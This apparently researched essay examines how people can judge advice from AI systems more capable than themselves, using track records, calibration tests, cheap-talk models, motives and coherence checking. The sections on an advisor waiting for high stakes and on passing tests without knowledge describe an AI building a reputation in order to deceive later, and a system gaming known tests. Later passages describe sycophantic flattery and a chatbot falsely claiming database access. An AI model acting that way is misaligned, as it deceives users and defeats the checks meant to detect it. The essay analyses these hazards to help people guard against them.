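Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty low enough that users could safely trust the models' answers, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The models in these experiments are now several years old, and current ones no longer make many of the same mistakes. But their abilities are still uneven, and users who predict a model's mistakes from how hard a question is for people will sometimes be wrong.

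Exams have a similar weakness. Teachers choose questions that expose the usual ways students misunderstand a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such tests are valid for a model only if it misunderstands things as humans do. If it doesn't, it can answer every question correctly and still fail to grasp the concept. Users also can't simply ask a model what it is able to do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that all the models tested were overconfident about which tasks they would complete. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't, but newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except for Anthropic's Claude models.

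All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could see where people's generalisations failed. Nobody can do that for advice about the distant future. AI systems also tend to be strongest where answers are easy to check, so their record probably overstates their accuracy elsewhere. A listener can reduce the problem by separately scoring one-month, one-year and five-year forecasts to see how quickly accuracy falls, but would still have to guess how accurate a fifty-year forecast is.

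### An advisor that waits for high stakes

The discussion so far has assumed that the advisor does its best on every question, but an advisor with its own aims might not. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel modelled a listener who doesn't know whether her advisor is a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, who would gain by misleading her. Only the advisor's actions can show that he is reliable, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy has a reason to do this too, because he can exploit his reputation later. He benefits from lying once the immediate gain exceeds what he could expect from staying trusted.

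Suppose an advisor may be a friend or an enemy, and the listener will never trust him again if she catches him lying. An enemy would gain $10 by lying about any of the next 100 questions and $100,000 by lying about question 101, so he would be foolish to lie before then. If she was 90% sure at the start that the advisor was a friend, she should still be 90% sure after 100 true answers, because a friend and an enemy would both have given them. The 3/*n* formula gives an error rate of at most 3%, yet if he is an enemy, his next answer will be a lie. She would learn more from the record if some enemies were impatient or doubted that question 101 would ever come, because they would have lied sooner.

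One precaution is to start with small stakes and raise them gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a game of repeated communication in which the stakes rise over time if the potential conflict of interest is large. In that game, though, it is the listener who knows how far the two sides' interests diverge. Starting small limits what an impatient liar can gain, but a patient one will wait until the stakes are high. It would be better to make important questions look like unimportant ones, so that the advisor can't tell when a lie would benefit it. That gets harder as the advisor becomes more capable, since it may notice differences that the listener has missed.

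An advisor can produce the same pattern without meaning to deceive anyone. High-stakes situations are often unusual, so a system that has learned mostly from ordinary cases may do well on hundreds of ordinary questions and badly on a high-stakes one.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

Probabilistic forecasts are harder to check. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Testers often look at whether she is calibrated. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which she said 70%, and on about 20% of the days for which she said 20%. But a forecaster can be calibrated and know nothing useful about tomorrow. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is calibrated.

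That trick needs a steady climate, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run even if an opponent who knows her method chooses the weather to make her forecasts fail. She has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict her forecasts exactly could send rain whenever she put the chance of rain below 50% and sunshine whenever she put it above. She prevents this by adjusting to her past errors and choosing at random between neighbouring figures, such as 49% and 51%.

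In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved that stricter tests than calibration have the same weakness. His result covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days, uses only the forecasts and the weather, and rarely fails someone who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any such test with high probability, whatever the weather does. In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to a broad class of tests with no fixed end, provided that the decision to fail a forecaster never depends on her predictions for later dates.

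The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who wants to pass, and Nature, who wants her to fail. If Nature has to go first and reveal the probabilities that govern the weather, the forecaster can repeat them and will probably pass, because the test rarely fails anyone who knows the truth. If the forecaster has to go first, she knows nothing about Nature's plan. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that going first is no disadvantage in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise. So some randomised way of forecasting will probably pass whatever Nature does. The forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the weather, as long as she knows how the test works.

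This does only limited damage to track records, because the proof shows that a method exists, but finding it may be impractical. Lance Fortnow and Vohra later described a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving very hard computational problems. The theorems also depend on the test being fair to experts even when the experts can't be sure what will happen. For eclipses or the combination of a safe, the tester can insist on definite answers, and an ignorant advisor will fail. The results matter most for subjects such as economics and politics, where a real expert often can't say more than "60%". In those subjects, a system could pass a known test without understanding the subject even if nobody intended to deceive, because a developer who trains it to do well on the test is looking for any method that passes.

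Testers can avoid the problem by comparing two forecasters. Suppose it rains on 90% of odd-numbered dates and 10% of even-numbered ones. Ann says "50%" every day, while Bob says "90%" on odd dates and "10%" on even ones. Both are calibrated. But if the more likely weather occurs on nine of the first ten days, Bob's forecasts gave that sequence about 40 times the probability that Ann's did. After 20 days at the same rate, the ratio is more than 1,500.

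Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that such a comparison can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. In the same year, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast that the other makes. On the days when Bob says "90%", Ann still says "50%" but it rains nine times out of ten, so she fails the check. Ann could pass alone because she only had to satisfy the test, but now she also has to forecast about as well as someone who knows the true probabilities. If neither forecaster knows them, the comparison may only show which of the two is less bad.

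### Reputations and other substitutes

Few people check an advisor even 30 times. Most rely on its reputation, which is what others say about its track record. This can work well in a small group, where many people have dealt with the advisor and can compare experiences. In larger groups, as Sperber and colleagues point out, people who can't judge someone's competence often pass on a good opinion of that person just because others hold it. Hearing the same praise from ten people adds little if they all got it from the same source. Information also gets lost as people pass it on. If each of five people in a chain has a 90% chance of passing on a report accurately, the report has only a 59% chance of arriving intact.

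Reputations can also become inflated as they spread. Sperber and colleagues give the example of religious leaders and gurus, whose followers may defer to them more than to any source the followers have tested themselves. When a guru says something that conflicts with their beliefs, followers often decide that he means something deeper, which he or his interpreters will have to explain. The temptation to do this is stronger when the advisor really is smarter than its listeners, because some of its correct answers will sound wrong to people who don't understand them. If listeners blame themselves whenever an answer sounds wrong, they won't trust the advisor any less even when it is wrong.

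People don't always trust so blindly. Sperber and colleagues observe that people started using Google because they could see it worked, and that they treat a high-ranking page as a good place to start but may still doubt what is on it. Many people probably treat chatbots the same way.

Magnus considers other ways to judge an answer, and argues that most of them work poorly with chatbots. Like Maynard, he thinks that a chatbot's polished, confident writing is poor evidence that it is right. A reader can therefore reject an absurd answer, but shouldn't put much weight on a plausible one. Asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. Someone who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot. Magnus recalls two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases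 were real, and it replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not access.

Current systems often can consult databases, so that example is dated. Magnus's argument that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has only a model of language is also dated to some extent. His argument that a single reliability figure for a chatbot would mean little holds up better, since accuracy varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the version. But that is a reason to keep separate records for narrow kinds of question and start again when the version changes, not to do without records. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and people sensibly trust one that has proved accurate, at least within the temperature range where someone has checked it.

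## Judging an advisor's honesty and interests

An advisor who plans to lie once the stakes are high enough can have a perfect track record until then, so a listener also needs some way to judge honesty. He can look for signs of lying in how the advisor speaks and behaves, but this hardly works even between people of equal ability. It works much better to ask what the advisor would gain by misleading him, provided the listener knows the advisor's motives.

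### Signs of lying

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of experiments in which a total of 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training or equipment and had to decide on the spot. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 52% of the lies, a difference of only nine percentage points.

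Police officers, judges and psychiatrists were no better than other people at telling lies from truths in the 19 studies that tested both groups on the same statements. Across the whole literature, professionals believed fewer statements than other people did, but they were no more accurate once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies.

Seeing the speaker helped little. People who watched silent video were right about half the time, while those who read a transcript did better, about as well as those who could hear the speaker. Bond and DePaulo think people wrongly expect lying to torment liars, so they look for fidgeting and a lack of eye contact. But most liars find their lies easy to excuse, and honest people who fear they won't be believed can look tormented too.

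These experiments don't show that liars usually go undetected. Many of the lies were trivial, and the experimenters hid the speakers' motives and gave the judges no time to investigate. Outside the laboratory, people who uncover a lie seldom say they detected it from the liar's behavior. They mostly learn the truth from other people or physical evidence, often days or months later.

Someone reading a chatbot's answers therefore loses little by not seeing a face. But they shouldn't expect to do better than the judges in these experiments, and they may do worse, since there is no obvious reason a machine's writing would differ when its answer is false.

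### What the advisor stands to gain

In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) compared the two methods directly. They had 32 students spend a boring 15 minutes watching a clock, then asked them to describe a high school course that they had loved or hated. Another student told each speaker that they could leave at once if they gave one opinion of the course, but would have to watch the clock for another 15 minutes if they gave the other. All 32 chose to leave, which for half of them meant lying.

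Other students then watched recordings and judged who had lied.

| What the judges saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| The speaker, without sound | 51% |
| The speaker, with sound | 58% |
| Only the instructions that gave the speaker a motive | 97% |
| The instructions, then the speaker without sound | 76% |
| The instructions, then the speaker with sound | 99% |

Judges who knew only the speaker's motive were nearly always right. Adding a silent video, which was useless by itself, made them considerably less accurate, apparently because some trusted what they thought they saw in the speaker's face over what they knew about the motive.

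The 97% is much higher than anyone could expect in ordinary life, because the researchers designed a motive that predicted every lie. Bond and colleagues contrast this with a murder defendant, who has a reason to deny the crime whether or not he did it, so the jury can't use his motive to tell whether the denial is true.

The same problem affects many judgments about AI systems. A company that wants its users to keep subscribing has that motive whatever the question is. Users who remember this may become warier of every answer, but they won't know which ones are bad. Motives help them tell good answers from bad only where the motives vary, for example if the system sometimes recommends the company's own products and sometimes gives advice about gardening.

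Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, worked out how a rational listener would take motives into account, and tested whether people do the same. In their model, an advisor chooses what to recommend by weighing the listener's benefit against her own:

λ × (listener's benefit) + (1 − λ) × (advisor's benefit)

The number λ measures the advisor's goodwill, from 0 if she cares only about herself to 1 if she cares only about the listener. The listener has to infer her likely reasons from her recommendation.

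Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain credit card is the best one for you. A friend who has studied the cards and has nothing to gain would recommend it only if it were the best, so if she recommends it, you can be sure it is. Now suppose she gets $1,000 if you sign up, and you think there is a 40% chance that she would recommend the card for the money even if it weren't the best. Her recommendation should then make you only 71% sure that it is. If that chance is only 10%, you should be 91% sure. You should be less sure in both cases because the bonus is another possible explanation for her recommendation.

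Oktar and his colleagues asked 626 American adults to imagine that a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommended a credit card and received a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 for doing so. They asked similar questions about houses and medicines. People gave the advice less weight as the bonus rose, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the advisor cared about them. Their average answers correlated closely with the model's predictions (0.94 to 0.99).

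A cruder rule, which subtracts the size of the incentive from the advisor's apparent goodwill, explained people's answers about as well. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 people, in which the advisor and the listener gained together, for example by splitting the credit card bonus equally. People trusted the advice more as the bonus grew, as a rational listener should, whereas the crude rule predicts that they would trust it less.

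So people can reason sensibly about motives when someone explains those motives to them. These experiments made that easy, since the researchers explained the incentives and, in the second experiment, excluded 83 people who hadn't understood that the two sides gained together. The cards and houses were also imaginary, so nobody could be right or wrong about them.

Motives may be harder to notice when they are mixed in with other information. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave the same imaginary cases to AI models, and the best of them followed the rational model closely. But when the models read transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, their opinions of the products were almost unrelated to their views of the sponsor's deal and the presenter's goodwill. A reminder to consider intentions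 and incentives helped somewhat. Those models are now out of date, and people may do better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use only short, tidy stories.

People also treat advice differently from answers that an advisor didn't mean them to see. In a game from Watson and Morgan's (2024) *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, two players estimated whether a picture had more blue or yellow dots, and by how many. The second player then saw either the first player's advice or the answer the first player had actually given. Competition between the players encouraged dishonest advice and made the second player less willing to change his answer. According to Wu and colleagues, people moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards an answer they had "spied" on. The difference is small but makes sense, because the first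 player had no reason to distort an answer meant for his own use.

An advisor can also mislead people without lying. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A listener who knows about the funding can ask what is missing, but he needs some idea of what else there was to report. This gets harder as the competence gap grows. An advisor who knows ten relevant facts, seven of which count against her advice, has only three to offer, while one who knows a thousand can go on giving true but one-sided reasons for as long as he is willing to listen. People are also not very good at allowing for deliberately misleading evidence. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, report limits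 to this ability even in a simple game where people guess a rectangle's size and position from clues.

### How much a biased advisor can tell you

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it takes no expense or effort and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk sometimes conveys nothing. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks job applicants how good they are, and they all say they are good. But if the advisor's interests differ only a little from the listener's, some information can get through. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what form that information takes.

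Suppose an advisor knows exactly what share *x* of your savings you should put into a certain fund. You know only that *x* is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Your loss is the square of the distance between the share you invest and *x*. The advisor earns a commission and would like you to invest slightly more, so her loss is the square of the distance between the share you invest and *x* + *b*. The number *b* is her bias, and you both know it.

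If *b* is 1/20, she wants you to invest five percentage points too much. If you believed her figures, she would add five points to each. Knowing this, you would subtract five, so she would add ten, and so on. You could therefore never believe an exact figure.

Vague advice can be believable even when the advisor wants you to invest slightly more than is best for you. Suppose she says only "a little", "some" or "a lot", and you respond by investing 7%, 30% or 73%. If the right share for you is 30%, she would like you to invest 35%. But "a lot" would make you invest 73%, which is far too much even for her, so she says "some".

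We can find how many such messages are possible by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, with one message for each. When you hear a message, your best response is to invest the midpoint of its interval. If *x* lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the advisor must have no preference between the two messages, or she would use one of them beyond its own interval. The share she wants, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between your two responses. If the lower interval has width *w* and the upper one width *v*, your responses are *x* − *w*/2 and *x* + *v*/2, and the point halfway between them is *x* + (*v* − *w*)/4. This equals *x* + *b* only if *v* = *w* + 4*b*, so each interval must be 4*b* wider than the one below it.

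If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has width *w*, their widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* has to be greater than zero, *N* messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

For *b* = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so she can use at most three. The table gives the limit for other biases, along with your typical error (the square root of your average squared error) when she uses that many messages.

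| Advisor's bias, *b* | Most messages possible | Your typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 22 | 2 points |
| 1/100 | 7 | 6 points |
| 1/20 | 3 | 13 points |
| 1/10 | 2 | 18 points |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 29 points |

An advisor with only one message says the same thing whatever she knows, so you learn nothing from her. If you ignored her and invested half your savings, your error would be 29 points.

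The advisor knows the right share exactly in every row of this table, but with a bias of 1/4 she is no more use to you than someone who knows nothing. A conflict of interest therefore limits what a listener can learn from cheap talk, however capable the advisor is. The model is deliberately simple. She can tell you more if she can offer reasons you can check, or if you can consult someone else.

Part of your loss comes from your own vigilance. If you could commit to following the figures of an advisor with a bias of 1/20, she would give you a figure five points too high, and you would be off by five points instead of 13. But you would need to be confident that her bias was that small.

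### When the listener doesn't know the bias

Nobody can say what *b* is for a present-day AI system, or even whether it is positive or negative. In variations on the same example, this uncertainty sometimes hurts the listener and sometimes helps him.

Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be unbiased or to want you to invest 50 percentage points too much. If you knew she was biased, you could learn nothing from her advice. Since you don't know, two messages can be informative, "less" and "more". The biased advisor always says "more", so if you hear "less", you know the advisor is unbiased and invest 19%. If you hear "more", you invest 57%. But when an unbiased advisor says "more", the right share is 69% on average, so you invest too little because she might have been biased.

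It is common sense to trust advice more when it goes against the advisor's interest, as when a salesman tells you not to buy. A patient liar can exploit this rule by giving up small gains to earn trust. The rule is also hard to apply to a machine if you don't know what its interest would be.

Now suppose the advisor's bias is 25 points, but you don't know whether she wants you to invest too much or too little. Her advice would be useless if you knew which, but because you don't, two messages can again be informative. You invest 31% or 69% depending on which you hear, and your typical error falls from 29 points to 22. She can't count on you to correct for her bias, because you don't know which way to correct. Being told about an advisor's bias can therefore leave you knowing less about the question you asked.

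In both examples the listener knows the odds. If he instead wrongly assumed that an advisor was unbiased, and she exaggerated every figure by 25 points, he would be off by 25 points each time, and nothing in the advice would reveal the error. People who use AI systems have little basis for estimating such odds and will probably rely on their impressions of the system.

### Warmth and apparent disinterest

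In January 2026, Maynard published the hypothesis that those impressions mislead people even when nothing about them is fake. He calls traits such as fluency, warmth and disinterest "honest non-signals" because they are real features of a chatbot but don't indicate what they would in a person.

Being attentive takes a person time and effort, so it is some evidence that they care. It is weaker evidence from a chatbot, which can be equally patient with millions of people at almost no extra expense. People also consider what an advisor stands to gain. They are on guard with a salesman who works on commission, but a chatbot appears to have no such interest. Maynard thinks this appearance is accurate because language models have no interests in the human sense, though the companies that run them may. That is open to dispute, because if training has given a system a tendency to steer people towards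 some result, its advice will be biased whether or not that tendency counts as an interest.

People learned long ago to ignore claims that take little effort to make, such as "the best coffee in town". Maynard argues that a chatbot's reply differs from such claims, which look effortless and come from someone who obviously wants to sell coffee. The reply seems to have taken effort, fits the user's own question, and comes with no visible motive.

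Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. Research on lying weakens one part of it, because people's manner was never a good guide to their honesty. Losing the visible signs of self-interest that normally warn people to be careful would be more serious.

Maynard's own reply is that much of human vigilance is learned, so people could come to discount a chatbot's charm as they did advertising. But buyers could recognize an advertisement and often found out that the product was bad, whereas a chatbot appears to be helping and many of its mistakes go unnoticed. Maynard expects people to stay more alert if they have been warned, know the subject, keep seeing errors, or are comparing several sources. If he is right, people are most at risk when they ask casual questions about unfamiliar subjects and the chatbot is their only source. He also speculates that sophisticated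 users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more and are good at justifying what they already believe, but he allows that the same experience could make them better judges.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers' explanation is that a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment.

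Some participants also saw a small warning icon, a button that let them check the answer, or a button they had to click before going on. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

Because all the answers were false, the experiment can't show whether conversational style affects people's ability to tell true answers from false ones. The style may just make people trust any answer more, true or false, which would still be harmful where bad advice is dangerous, as it is with cancer. To find out, researchers would need to give some participants true answers in the same two styles.

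### Flattery

Flattery, unlike conversational style, changes the content of the advice. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people which of several answers they prefer and adjusting the model to produce more answers of that kind. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. Maynard cites a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues found that models trained this way adjusted their answers to match users' beliefs, including false ones. Human judges sometimes preferred a convincingly written flattering answer to a correct one, and so did the automated systems that stand in for human judges during training.

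Flattery from an AI is hard to recognise by looking for a motive. A human flatterer usually wants something, and people can often guess what. But a model can flatter without planning to please anyone, because training has favoured agreeable answers. Maynard therefore suspects that people will notice flattery from an AI less often than flattery from a person, and proposes experiments to test this.

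Flattery also makes people overconfident. Suppose again that you get 70% of two-choice questions right and your advisor gets 95%, with independent mistakes. When she agrees with you, you can be about 98% sure of the answer. But if she agrees with whatever you say, you are still right only 70% of the time, however much she knows, because her answer just repeats yours. If you can't tell which kind of advisor you have, you may be 98% confident in answers that are wrong 30% of the time.

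A listener can test for flattery fairly easily, unlike most kinds of dishonesty, even when the advisor is much more capable than he is. He can ask the question without revealing his opinion, or ask it twice in separate conversations while pretending to hold opposite views. If the answer changes to match the view he expressed, he learns that the advisor is flattering him, but not which answer is right. If the answer stays the same, the advisor probably isn't flattering him on that question, but could still be wrong, or biased in a way that doesn't depend on what he thinks.

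## Checking advice against what one already believes

A listener who can't tell whether an advisor is honest can still judge whether its answer is believable. The simplest way is to compare the answer with their own beliefs, which is called coherence checking. Sperber and colleagues point out that nobody could compare a claim with everything they know, so the check covers only the few beliefs that come to mind as they take in the claim.

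When people see or hear for themselves that a belief is wrong, they usually change it. If you think Joan is in the garden and then hear her talking in the living room, you will change your mind about where she is. You have more of a choice when someone else tells you something, because the speaker may be wrong. You might reject the claim, as you would if a drunk in the street told you there was a white elephant around the corner. Or you might correct your belief. If Gil looks to be in his early twenties but tells you he is 29, you will probably accept it, since he knows his own age and you were guessing from his face.

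Deciding what to believe is harder when you trust the speaker but are also confident in a belief that contradicts what they say. Suppose Gil seems to be in his early twenties, but Lucy, whom you trust, says he must be in his early thirties. You have to become less sure of either your own estimate or Lucy, and it isn't obvious which. Sperber and colleagues think that people notice such conflicts automatically but typically have to decide consciously how to resolve them.

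A much more capable advisor will often contradict what its listener believes, because it is most useful when it corrects him. When the advice conflicts with his belief, he can infer that at least one of them is wrong, but he can't tell which from the conflict alone.

### Judging the claim and the advisor together

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, studied what scientists can learn from instruments that may not be working properly. Their approach also applies to human sources. In its simplest form, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random. The listener doesn't know which kind he is dealing with, so he uses each report to revise both how likely he thinks the claim is to be true and how likely he thinks the source is to be reliable. He does this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities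 given new evidence.

Suppose you think a claim has a 10% chance of being true. You also think your advisor is equally likely to be accurate, meaning right 99% of the time, or guessing. It tells you the claim is true. The table shows what would happen on average in 2,000 cases like this.

| Advisor and claim | Number of cases | Advisor says the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advisor, true claim | 100 | 99 |
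| Accurate advisor, false claim | 900 | 9 |
| Guessing advisor, true claim | 100 | 50 |
| Guessing advisor, false claim | 900 | 450 |

The advisor says the claim is true in 608 cases. The claim is true in 149 of them, so your belief in it should rise from 10% to about 25%. The advisor is an accurate one, rather than one that guesses, in 108 of them, so your trust, meaning the probability that it is an accurate advisor, should fall from 50% to about 18%. Trust falls because an accurate advisor rarely says an unlikely claim is true, since such claims are rarely true, while a guessing advisor says so half the time.

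If you had started out 99% sure that the advisor was accurate, your belief in the claim would have risen to about 88%, and your trust in the advisor would have fallen only to 96%. That much trust has to come from something other than the claim, such as a good track record.

In this model, your trust in an advisor falls whenever it makes a claim you think is probably false and rises whenever it makes one you think is probably true. The losses add up if you never find out who was right. In the next table, an advisor you trust at 99% makes four unrelated claims, each of which you think has a 10% chance of being true.

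| Claim | Your trust beforehand | Your belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 88% |
| Second | 96% | 77% |
| Third | 82% | 51% |
| Fourth | 50% | 25% |

All four claims may be true. An advisor that knows more than you do will tell you surprising truths more often than an ordinary advisor would, and you could conclude from them that it is guessing. Your arithmetic would be correct, but your starting estimate of 10% would be too low if claims you consider this unlikely turn out to be true much more often than one time in ten. If you suspect that you know too little about the subject to be so confident, you should start closer to 50%. If you started at 30% and half trusted the advisor, your belief in the claim would rise to 56%, and your trust in the advisor would fall only to 38%.

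The model also shows that coherence checking separates good advice from bad only to the extent that your existing beliefs already favour the good advice. Suppose you accept a claim if you think it more likely than not after hearing the advisor. With an advisor you half trust, you will reject every claim you initially thought less than about 25% likely. With one you trust at 99%, you will accept every claim you initially thought more than about 1.5% likely. Either way, if a set of claims all seem equally unlikely to you, you will accept all of them or none, regardless of which are true.

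### Whether people reason this way

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their opinion of a speaker based on what the speaker says. They asked 131 people to rate the reliability of various characters from 0 to 10, read something each character had said, and rate them again. On average, ratings fell by 1.1 points after a surprising statement, such as the claim that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and rose by about half a point after an expected one, such as the claim that it helps to drink plenty.

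When the researchers repeated this with 79 other people, the expected statements again raised the ratings, but the surprising ones lowered them by only 0.2 points, which could have been chance. The statements may not have been surprising enough. Similar participants in a parallel experiment had initially rated how convincing they were at 4.3 out of 10, compared with 3.0 the first time.

In a further experiment, which made no mention of reliability, 416 people read two statements by the same character and rated only the second. This statement was neutral, such as that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks and strokes. Participants found it 0.6 points more convincing when the character's first statement was expected than when it was surprising, though nobody had told them that the surprising statements were false. As Collins and colleagues point out, people were judging the speaker on a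 likely track record instead of a real one.

When a character seemed unreliable, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, his endorsement made people believe the claim less, which the coin-toss model doesn't allow. Belief fell by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. This fits a related model by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can be wrong more often than a coin toss. Suppose you think an advisor is equally likely to be right 99% of the time, half the time or 1% of the time. If it asserts something you consider 10% likely, your belief stays at 10%, but you now think there is a 59% chance that the advisor is nearly always wrong. If it then asserts a second claim you consider 10% likely, your belief in that claim falls to about 3.5%. A capable advisor whose true claims seem unlikely could therefore make people believe them less by asserting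 them.

Agreement from others can restore some of the lost trust. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that people lowered their opinion of a source that made an unlikely claim, then raised it again as further reports agreed. In the original example, if two more advisors you half trust independently make the same claim, your belief in it rises to 73% and your trust in the first advisor recovers to 49%.

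Judging sources by what they say may not make people more accurate. In *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018) simulated groups of 4 to 100 agents trying to work out whether a claim was true. The agents received evidence that was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, and also told each other what they thought. Some adjusted their trust in each source according to how well its reports matched their current beliefs, while others gave every source the same moderate trust throughout. The two kinds of agent were almost equally accurate, and the researchers report the same result for agents learning from a single source.

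One likely reason is that an agent who starts out wrong loses trust in the sources that could correct it. The simulated agents were roughly equals, though, so the result may not hold when one source knows far more than the rest.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000.

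That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how likely it was to be bad. Still, a professional given it as advice might well have rejected it. Professionals know what good moves look like, which helps them judge suggestions in most games. But their knowledge came from human play, so it was least helpful where the program had found something humans had missed. AlphaGo's win in the first game was a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt, but one game is a short track record.

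The result did not simply prove the commentators wrong, although the story is usually told that way. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) notes that move 37 did not win the game by itself, since expert commentary put Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage in the last part of the game. When the experts' assessment of who was winning differed from the program's, there was no stronger player who could judge which was right.

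Lee made a surprising move of his own, the 78th in the fourth game, and went on to win. Google gave it the same 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human. But Garlock (2016) reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, reviewed the game carefully and became convinced that the move didn't work. In his view, it won only because AlphaGo responded with a serious mistake. If Redmond is right, two equally surprising moves differed greatly in quality, and experts needed long analysis to tell which was better.

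### Too little knowledge to notice a conflict

A beginner watching the second game would probably have seen nothing odd about move 37, or about a real blunder. Experts risk rejecting good advice because it contradicts what they know, while people who know little about a subject risk accepting bad advice because they know nothing that contradicts it.

In the Bayesian model, someone with no opinion gives a claim a 50% chance. If an advisor he half trusts asserts it, his belief rises to about 75% whether the claim is true or false, and his trust in the advisor doesn't change. Someone in this position, like the students who had to learn made-up Hopi words, can only go by the source. *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) found signs around the world that people give a statement more credence when it comes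 from a scientist. That is sensible as long as the source really is a scientist, but it doesn't help them tell a scientist's good statements from the bad ones.

Most people know at least a little about health. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) tested how well 99 students at a Polish university could judge AI-written health advice. Each student read one of three GPT-4-written conversations in which an AI assistant advised someone about exercise and mental health. One conversation was accurate. Another made plausible claims with no scientific support, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain" or can fully replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The third relied on invented science, including the claim that electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles realign the brain's pathways.

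Before reading, the students answered nine questions about intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's own beliefs may be wrong. For example, they said how much they agreed that their views on health could turn out wrong.

| Conversation | Average credibility, from 1 to 7 | Correlation between humility and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.3 | −0.04 |
| Mildly pseudoscientific | 3.7 | −0.39 |
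| Strongly pseudoscientific | 3.4 | −0.46 |

The students clearly found the accurate conversation more credible than the other two. But they rated the invented science only slightly lower than the milder claims, and the difference could have been due to chance. Rządeczka and colleagues infer that people either detect pseudoscience or don't, without registering how bad it is. With only 33 students in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Similar ratings would also be likely if the students had no beliefs that helped them tell the invented science from the milder claims. Someone who doesn't know how muscles affect the brain has little reason to find magnetic realignment less likely than detoxification.

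The humbler students believed the pseudoscience less than other students did, but didn't believe the accurate advice any less. If this holds up, this kind of humility is more valuable than general suspicion, which makes people reject good and bad advice alike. The result is a little surprising, since people who doubt their own beliefs would seem to have less reason to reject claims that contradict them. Rządeczka and colleagues suggest that humble people start examining a claim more readily. They also suggest that humility evolved to help people cope with uncertain information, though their data don't test this.

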